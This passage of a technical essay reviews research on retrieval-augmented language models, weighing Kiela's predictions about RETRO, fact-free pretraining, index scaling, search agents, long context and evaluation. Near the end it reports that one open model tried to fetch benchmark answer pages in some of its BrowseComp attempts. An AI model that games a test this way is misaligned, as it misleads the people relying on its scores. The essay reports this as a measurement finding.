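Kiela was suspicious of RETRO. He said that he had tried several times to reproduce it and failed, and that the lack of a good open-source version was probably evidence against it. In his view, it helped only if the developer also put retrieved passages in the prompt, as in ordinary RAG.

A team led by NVIDIA had already reproduced part of it. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, trained RETRO models with up to 9.5 billion parameters and released their code. At 1.5 billion parameters, RETRO had a perplexity of 8.10, better than the 10.18 of an ordinary GPT-style model. Across nine standard language tasks, however, RETRO's average accuracy was only 0.4 to 0.7 points higher.

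On Natural Questions, after training on the task, the systems scored as follows:

| System | Exact match |
|---|---|
| GPT-style model without retrieval | 36.1% |
| RETRO, NVIDIA's version | 40.9% |
| RETRO, DeepMind's version | 45.5% |
| GPT-style model with passages in the prompt | 50.9% |
| RETRO++ | 54.1% |

RETRO++, NVIDIA's hybrid, puts the best passage in the prompt and feeds in the rest through cross-attention. That change added 13.2 points. NVIDIA's results contradict Kiela's claim that nobody could reproduce RETRO, but they support his practical complaint, since plain RETRO answered questions less well than a normal model with passages in its prompt. Pre-training with retrieval still seems to have helped, because RETRO++ beat that normal model by 3.2 points.

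The follow-up makes RETRO's special design look even less important. In *InstructRetro*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) took a 43-billion-parameter model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion with RETRO's retrieval. The resulting 48-billion-parameter model took only 2.58% more GPU hours to train than a comparison model trained on the same amount of text, and its perplexity roughly matched that of ordinary models four times larger.

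They then trained both models to follow instructions and gave both the same retrieved passages in the prompt. The retrieval-trained model did about 7% better on short questions (in relative terms), 10% better on long answers and 16% better on summaries. But these gains came with RETRO's extra network and cross-attention switched off. Switching them on changed the score on Natural Questions from 38.9% to 38.6%.

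This comparison somewhat favours the simpler version, because the researchers had also switched those parts off during instruction training. Kiela cited InstructRetro as an attempt to instruction-tune a whole retrieval system, but it wasn't one. Still, the benefit seems to come from how the model was trained. Wang and colleagues suspect that training with retrieved text taught the model to use its prompt better. Atlas gained in a similar way from pre-training with retrieved passages.

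### Does retrieval have to be part of pre-training?

Kiela left open whether a model has to be trained with retrieval from the start, but he thought, with good reason, that RETRO's own results suggested it doesn't. Borgeaud and colleagues also took finished models, froze their weights and trained only the new retrieval parts, using 3% as many sequences as the original pre-training. These models performed nearly as well as a RETRO trained from scratch. InstructRetro also added retrieval late, and kNN-LM needs no extra training.

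Ordinary pre-training rewards a model for predicting every token, including names and dates, so the trained model has many facts in its weights. To build a model that holds no facts, developers have to change pre-training.

*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) did this by leaving facts out of the training loss, the score that training is meant to reduce. Memorizing a fact doesn't lower the loss, so the model learns to look it up in a database instead. The paper reported results competitive with those of significantly larger models.

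Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, extended the method to general web text, and their system is the closest thing so far to what Kiela described. Smaller models first mark the facts in the training text. In "The antidote to heparin is protamine", they would mark "protamine". Training then covers every token except the marked ones:

loss = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens), summed over tokens outside the marked facts

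The model also learns to produce a special marker where a fact should go. The system uses the model's internal vector at that point as the search query and pastes the best match from the index into the text. A second loss trains these vectors to match questions that the marked facts answer. One network therefore both retrieves and generates, and it learns the two jobs together, much as Kiela wanted.

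The largest version has 360 million parameters. On articles from Simple English Wikipedia, it had a lower perplexity than a model of the same size trained on 40 times more data. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, it scored about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are strong results for such a small model, but both tests suit it. Feldman and colleagues chose the Simple English articles because the index probably covers their facts, and SimpleQA Verified mostly tests recall. The weights also still hold some facts, since any that the marking step misses can end up there.

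### How large should the index be?

Kiela also asked what scaling laws would look like if memory moved to the index. A scaling law is a formula that predicts performance from quantities such as model size and the amount of training text. He guessed that the bigger the index, the better.

The first large open study, *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024), came out seven months after the lecture. It used an index of 1.4 trillion tokens and found that a small model with retrieval could beat larger ones without it on knowledge-heavy tasks. Indexing text also takes less compute than training on it, so retrieval gave better results for the same amount of training compute.

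Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, have since fitted a scaling law to models with between 30 million and 3 billion parameters:

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C × (N / 10⁹)^(−δ) × (D / 10N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR / 10⁹)

L is the loss on the correct answer, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the index. P is the loss without retrieval, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to each test. On Natural Questions, δ is about 0.6, so the same index reduces loss about four times as much for a model a tenth of the size, if both models were trained on the same number of tokens per parameter.

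The pattern reversed when Singh and colleagues measured accuracy on multiple-choice tests, where larger and better-trained models gained more from retrieval. Retrieval raised the probability that a small model assigned to the right answer, but often not enough to exceed the probability it assigned to the wrong ones.

The gains also levelled off early. In the median case, an index with one token per parameter, or a billion tokens for a billion-parameter model, gave 91% of the largest improvement. But Singh and colleagues tested indexes of only up to 20 tokens per parameter, with a fixed retriever, and many of their questions did not depend on rare facts. The results do not show that a hospital can leave most of its procedures out of the index, since the answer to a question may be on one particular page.

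Much of the benefit comes from text the model has already seen. For the larger models, an index built from their own training data gave 72–92% of the gain from new text. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) found that matching the MMLU gain from this kind of retrieval took nearly five times as much pre-training compute on average, but only 2.88 times as much for their largest model. Models evidently don't learn a lot of the usable information in their training data, though larger models miss less of it.

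### Can a model reason without stored facts?

The main objection to Kiela's idea is that reasoning and knowledge may not be fully separable. Suppose a patient's platelet count drops a week after they start heparin. To search for the right page, a system needs some idea that the two might be connected. To understand that page, it also has to know what platelets are, and it is hard to say whether that is a fact or part of knowing English.

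Fang and colleagues found that retrieval helps much more with recall than with hard reasoning. They gave an index to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and had a second model re-rank the search results. Its score rose from 1.5% to 74.0% on SimpleQA, but only from 30.6% to 34.8% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Singh and colleagues likewise concluded that even with better retrieval, a model still needs knowledge and skill in its weights, especially for reasoning-heavy tasks. When they searched with queries close to the correct answer, performance improved on knowledge-heavy tasks but barely changed on others.

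Some evidence points the other way. On MMLU, Fang and colleagues found that retrieval was worth about 6.2 times the compute in science and mathematics subjects, compared with 2.5 times in the humanities. They suggest that retrieved text may help a model work through a problem as well as supply facts. But their models had gone through ordinary pre-training, so the experiment shows the effect of adding an index and provides little evidence about removing stored knowledge.

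Feldman and colleagues did keep facts out of their models, and reported that the models did as well as ordinary ones on tests of language understanding. But these models had only 360 million parameters, and no model that small reasons very well, so they had little reasoning ability to lose. The decisive experiment would be to train a large model this way and test it on hard problems. For now, the evidence supports moving rare facts such as doses and dates into an index, but gives little reason to think a capable model could do without background knowledge.

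### Would such a model stop hallucinating?

Kiela said that a model with no knowledge of its own "can't hallucinate". By hallucination he meant only output that does not match the source taken as the truth, and he complained that people call any mistake a hallucination. The system's owner decides what counts as the truth, and might accept only peer-reviewed papers. Kiela also wanted users to be able to turn hallucination up for creative writing.

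On this definition, a system can be badly wrong without hallucinating. If a nurse asks about heparin and the index returns the warfarin dose, a model that copies it faithfully has not hallucinated in Kiela's sense. A model with no stored facts can also still hallucinate by misreading a passage, dropping the word "not" or combining two passages wrongly. Removing facts from the weights eliminates one important source of hallucination, but the claim that such a model "can't" hallucinate is too strong.

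The 2021 study he cited, by Kurt Shuster, Kiela and others, supports a more modest claim. They trained chatbots to use retrieved text, and human judges found substantially less invented content in the replies. The benefit seems to vary a lot between systems. In the RETRO++ study, Wang and colleagues measured how often models produced names and other specific items that the reference text did not support. When each model always chose its most likely next token, the rate was 39.87% for the ordinary model and 37.42% for RETRO. With more random sampling, the rates were almost equal.

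Models can also fail to use what they retrieve. Fang and colleagues examined why retrieval sometimes did not help and concluded that the model ignored the text more often than it was misled by it. Wang and colleagues gave a retrieved passage to an ordinary GPT-style model that had not been trained to use one, and its accuracy fell to around 24.5%, about half its normal score or less. They suspected the opposite problem, that the model was paying too much attention to irrelevant text. Both failures strengthen Kiela's case for training models to use retrieval.

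### Keeping legally risky text in the index

Kiela saw a legal use for the same separation. A developer could train a model only on text that is safe to use and keep riskier material, such as copyrighted books, in an index. If a rights holder objected, the developer could delete the book from the index, and no trace would remain in the weights. This would also solve the problem of incomplete deletion that firms face under the GDPR.

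His example was SILO, which Sewon Min, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues built in 2023. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 228 billion tokens of public-domain and permissively licensed text. The model did poorly on kinds of text missing from that collection, such as news. Adding an index of the missing kinds of text closed about 90% of the gap in perplexity with a model trained on the Pile, much of which is under copyright. This is a strong result, but perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, and SILO's best results used kNN-LM, which bases its predictions partly on words found in the index.

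This arrangement may be legally riskier than Kiela hoped. In a pre-publication report of May 2025, the US Copyright Office noted that retrieval systems also copy works. It considered such copying less likely to be "transformative", a consideration in the fair-use defence, when a system summarizes or shortens the retrieved works instead of linking to them.

A US trial judge ruled in June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, that training a language model on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. That case did not concern retrieval. In November 2025 another judge allowed news publishers to pursue claims that the AI company Cohere, whose product uses retrieval, had produced summaries that substitute for their articles. She did not decide whether Cohere had broken the law.

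SILO keeps copyrighted text in an index on the assumption that training on it is legally riskier. These decisions suggest, if anything, the opposite, since a court may be more willing to excuse training than a stored copy that the system uses to write a substitute. A developer can still remove a work from an index far more easily than from trained weights, but removing it does not undo past copying.

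## Searching at answer time: when to search, how much to read and how to measure success

Even a good index helps only if the system searches it at the right moment. kNN-LM searches for every token, which is wasteful because a model can write "the" without looking anything up. Most RAG systems search only once, using the user's question, and can miss necessary information if the answer depends on several facts. For example, if a nurse asks for the antidote to the drug in the ward's clot-prevention procedure, the system has to identify the drug before it can search for the antidote.

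Kiela wanted systems to learn when a search is worth the compute. His main example was FLARE, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues described in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023). FLARE relies on the fact that language models tend to give their own words a low probability when they lack the relevant knowledge.

1. The model drafts its next sentence without searching.
2. If every token's probability is above a threshold, the system keeps the sentence.
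3. Otherwise, the system removes the doubtful words and searches with the rest, or turns the doubtful part into a question and searches with that.
4. The model rewrites the sentence with the retrieved passages in its prompt.

Suppose the model drafts "The antidote to heparin is vitamin K" but gives "vitamin K" a low probability. Vitamin K is an antidote to warfarin, so a search for the full sentence might return pages about the wrong drug. If the query leaves out "vitamin K", the search is more likely to find protamine, the correct antidote.

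Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE on a GPT-3.5 model, with no extra training. These are the results on 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that need two facts from Wikipedia:

| When the system searches | Search text | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 28.2% |
| Once | The question | 39.4% |
| Every sentence | The previous sentence | 39.0% |
| Every 16 tokens | The previous 16 tokens | 43.2% |
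| Every sentence | A draft of the next sentence | 48.8% |
| When the draft is doubtful (FLARE) | The draft without its doubtful words | 51.0% |

Most of the improvement came from better search queries. Timing mattered less here, and accuracy stopped rising once the system ran searches for about 60% of sentences. Timing mattered more on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need common sense, where a single search lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. FLARE brought no significant gain on two other tasks.

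A developer sets FLARE's threshold for searching, so FLARE doesn't learn when to search. It also misses mistakes that the model makes with confidence. When Jiang and colleagues instead prompted the model to write its own search requests, the model scored only 42.4%. This result supports Kiela's view that models would need training to search well.

### Learning to search from rewards

Kiela saw FLARE as part of a trend towards agents, systems in which a model chooses its own actions. He expected retrieval to become one tool among many and said "we're gonna need RL" (reinforcement learning) to teach models to use such tools properly. RL scores a model's attempts and makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. It suits web search because a developer can't train Bing along with the model but can check whether the final answer is right.

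Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models this way in *Search-R1*. One of their example questions is where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born.

1. The model reads the question and reasons that it must first identify the singer.
2. It writes a search request about the perfume.
3. The system adds the top Wikipedia passages to the text. The model reads that the singer is Britney Spears, then searches for her birthplace.
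4. It answers "McComb, Mississippi".
5. In training, a program compares each answer with the reference and gives a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

A model trained with the same rewards but no search guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston". The training update skips the retrieved words because the model did not write them. When Jin and colleagues included those words in the update, the average score fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

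That 43.1% is the average over seven sets of questions for a model with 7 billion parameters. Frozen RAG with the same retriever averaged 30.4%, and reinforcement learning without search averaged 27.6%. The gain over RAG was large on questions that need several facts, such as those in HotpotQA (29.9% to 43.3%), and smaller on TriviaQA (58.5% to 63.8%). But the RAG baseline was not trained on the task, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from searching repeatedly. A model trained to answer after a single search would have been a fairer comparison.

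The perfume example also shows a limit of the reward. After finding the birthplace, the model searched again for the location of McComb, although it already had the answer. Jin and colleagues capped the number of actions at four but did not penalize searches, so training did little to discourage unnecessary ones. They also kept the retriever frozen, so the result only partly supports Kiela's prediction that end-to-end training would win.

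Search agents have improved a lot since then. BrowseComp tests them on questions with short answers that take persistent browsing to find, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 91.5%. Small models can do well too. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) started from a 9-billion-parameter model that scored 18.3%. Training it on examples of successful searches raised the score to 55.5%, and the paper's version of reinforcement learning raised it to 61.6%.

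A more standard version of reinforcement learning lowered the score to 47.0%, which Pang and colleagues attribute to searches that became too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Kiela was right that developers would use reinforcement learning for this, but here most of the improvement came from imitation, and reinforcement learning helped only after the researchers adapted it to very long searches.

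### How much to read

A listener asked whether models with very long context windows could replace retrieval. Kiela replied that a model could read all of *Harry Potter* to find the name of Harry's owl, but that this would be very inefficient because most of the book has nothing to do with the owl.

The arithmetic favours him. Reading 1,000,000 tokens instead of five passages of 200 tokens means reading 1,000 times as much text. In ordinary attention, the model compares every token with every other, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the length:

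1,000,000² / 1,000² = 1,000,000

Much of a model's other work grows only in proportion to the text, so the total cost rises less than a millionfold. OpenAI's standard price for GPT-6 Astra is $10 per million input tokens, so the long prompt costs about $10 and the short one about a cent.

Caching weakens this argument. If many people ask about the same book, the system can process it once and reuse the stored results. A question and answer of 200 tokens then add about 200 million comparisons, instead of the trillion needed to read the book from scratch. That is still well over 100 times as many as the same exchange needs with five passages. Caching also helps less when the text changes. If a hospital changes a page near the start of the prompt, the system generally has to process everything after it again.

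Kiela also predicted that the two approaches would converge. He said developers would make long contexts more efficient by making attention sparse, so that the model uses only part of the text, which would be retrieval "behind the scenes".

This has largely happened, at least in some leading open models. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes models that accept a million tokens and combine two kinds of attention. One compresses the stored record of earlier text, scores the compressed entries for relevance and attends to the best matches, much as a retriever does. The other compresses the text far more heavily but still attends to all of it, which is more like skimming the whole book. At a million tokens, the larger model uses 27% as much computation per token as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for stored text. V3.2 already used sparse attention, so the saving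 over ordinary attention should be greater.

Here the search is part of the neural network, so in that respect it is closer to Kiela's RAG 2.0 than to frozen RAG. However, it does not replace an outside index. At 500 tokens a page, a hospital's 3,000 pages of procedures come to 1.5 million tokens, too many for the window. OpenAI's coding tool Codex also adds ordinary search to a long context, so GPT-6 Astra can search earlier parts of a session that no longer fit in the window.

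Cost aside, it is less clear which approach gives better answers. Zhuowan Li and others at Google found in 2024 that models given the full text usually did better, though retrieval was much cheaper. More text can also make answers worse. *RECON* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds to Search-R1 a small model that summarizes retrieved passages before the agent reads them. This shortened the agent's context by 35% and raised average accuracy from 43.1% to 44.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 30.3% to 34.7% for a smaller one. Some of that gain may have come from the extra passages and searches that the shorter text made room for.

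Kiela cited "Lost in the Middle", a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and others at Stanford, as evidence that models read long prompts badly. Liu and his colleagues found that models used passages at the start and end of a prompt well but often missed those in between. Kiela thought this showed how brittle frozen RAG was, because the order of the passages could decide whether the answer was right.

The effect seems much weaker in the best current models, at least on simple recall. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test in which the model must find a particular one of eight similar items in a conversation of 512,000 to 1 million tokens. Its predecessor scored 73.8%. OpenAI doesn't break the result down by position, but if the items were spread evenly and every lost point came from the middle third, the score there would be about 89%.

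Recalling something from a long text is an easy task, though. *Stop Saying RAG Is Dead* (Husain and Clavié, 2025) summarizes Kelly Hong's research on "context rot" and reports that performance fell markedly as prompts grew, even on simple tasks. Distracting passages caused failures that tests based on matching words had missed. The models studied date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well perform better.

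### What to search with

Kiela doubted that dedicated vector databases would last. He thought that BM25, the word-counting method, was much more efficient, and that re-rankers, which reorder the first search results, probably worked just as well. He also noticed that the products were converging, with vector-database companies adding word search and ordinary databases such as Postgres adding vectors.

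That convergence has continued. MongoDB made vector search generally available in December 2023 and Oracle added it to its main database in 2024, while specialists such as Pinecone, Weaviate and Qdrant now offer word-based search too. A hospital that already uses Postgres has little reason to buy a separate product for a few thousand pages, though a company searching billions of vectors might. Husain and Clavié report similar advice about graph databases, which Postgres or even a plain spreadsheet-style file can often replace. The specialists were still in business in 2025, so Kiela's forecast of convergence has held up better than his suggestion that they might disappear.

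Using one vector per document also has a mathematical limit. Suppose each vector is a single number and three documents are represented by 1, 2 and 3. A positive query ranks the third document first and a negative query ranks the first document first, so no query can rank the second document first. Longer vectors allow many more orderings, but Orion Weller and others at Google DeepMind and Johns Hopkins University showed in 2025 that with vectors of any fixed length, some combinations of documents can never be ranked highest together.

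Weller and colleagues built a test to expose this weakness, using simple statements about what people like. Leading embedding models found fewer than a fifth of the right documents in their top 100 results, while BM25 found most of them. Ordinary searches should be less affected, since they aren't designed to expose the weakness. It helps to keep a vector for each word, as ColBERT does. Husain and Clavié cite models of this kind with 150 million parameters that beat alternatives with 7 billion on reasoning tasks.

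Some agents search without vectors. Anthropic's Claude Code looks through a programmer's files with plain text search, and its creator, Boris Cherny, has said that this worked better than the vector index in an early version. Text search suits code because function names have exact spellings, and an agent can try another word if the first one fails.

For harder questions in ordinary language, dense retrieval still helps a lot. The best evidence comes from BrowseComp-Plus, which replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents so that researchers can compare systems under the same conditions (*CAFE*, 2026). In results reported in 2025, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with BM25 and 70.1% with a strong dense retriever, while making fewer searches. Even a capable agent could not fully make up for a weaker retriever. This counts against Kiela's enthusiasm for BM25, but not against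 his doubts about vector databases, because an ordinary database can store the same vectors.

### How to measure success

Developers usually judge a RAG system by its final answers. Kiela called this "sort of okay", but it can hide bad retrieval. Suppose a nurse asks for a heparin dose, the search returns only pages about warfarin, and the model gives the right dose based on its training. The answer would count as correct, but if the hospital later changed its dose, the system would still give the old one.

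Some frameworks tried to fix this by taking the harmonic mean of a retrieval score and an answer score. Kiela called these "very shoddy", mainly because there were no good datasets for measuring retrieval. Combining the scores also hides which part has failed. A system with 0.9 for retrieval and 0.3 for its answers gets 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.45, and so does one with the scores reversed.

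Separate scores are more useful. Ragas, an open-source toolkit that Shahul Es and others introduced in 2023, splits an answer into statements and has a language model check each one against the retrieved passages. If the passages support three of four statements, the answer scores 0.75 for faithfulness. Another score estimates how much of the retrieved text is relevant to the question.

Es and colleagues checked these scores against human judgments on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. When people compared two answers for faithfulness, Ragas chose the same answer 95% of the time. For the relevance of retrieved text, agreement was only 70%, where guessing would give 50%. This fits Kiela's remark that it is very difficult to tell whether retrieval is right. Relevance is also only part of good retrieval. Husain and Clavié note that a RAG system needs passages that together cover all the necessary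 facts, while traditional search measures concentrate on the top result.

Agents make measurement harder still because they choose their own searches. In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents depend on what they already know. Without tools, one model answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. In BrowseComp-Plus, annotators have marked the documents that support each answer. When the four models the researchers examined retrieved one of these documents, the evidence appeared in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 25–32% of the time.

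They then removed all the supporting documents and let the agents search what was left. The average score fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when the agents answered without searching. Fan and colleagues consider this a failure, since a good agent should keep a plausible answer when its search finds nothing. But in a hospital, dropping an unsupported answer could be the right thing to do, since by Kiela's standard a model should say only what it has evidence for. The difference between an agent that admits it found nothing and one that gives a wrong answer is crucial for a nurse, but the score doesn't measure it.

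Agents can also find the test itself online. Pang and colleagues found that one open model tried to open pages with benchmark material in 11.2% of its attempts. When they blocked those pages, the model's BrowseComp score fell from 63.4% to 58.3%. The other four models they checked lost between 0.1 and 2.7 points.

Fan and colleagues wrote 335 questions that depend on obscure facts published in the previous 90 days, so that models could rely less on memory. Every model they tested scored below 2% without search. With search, scores were 25–40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both tests. The models also ranked differently. In figures that Pang and colleagues collected from several reports, GPT-5.2 scores higher than Gemini 3 Pro on BrowseComp (65.8% to 59.2%) but lower on the newer questions (28.0% to 51.0%).
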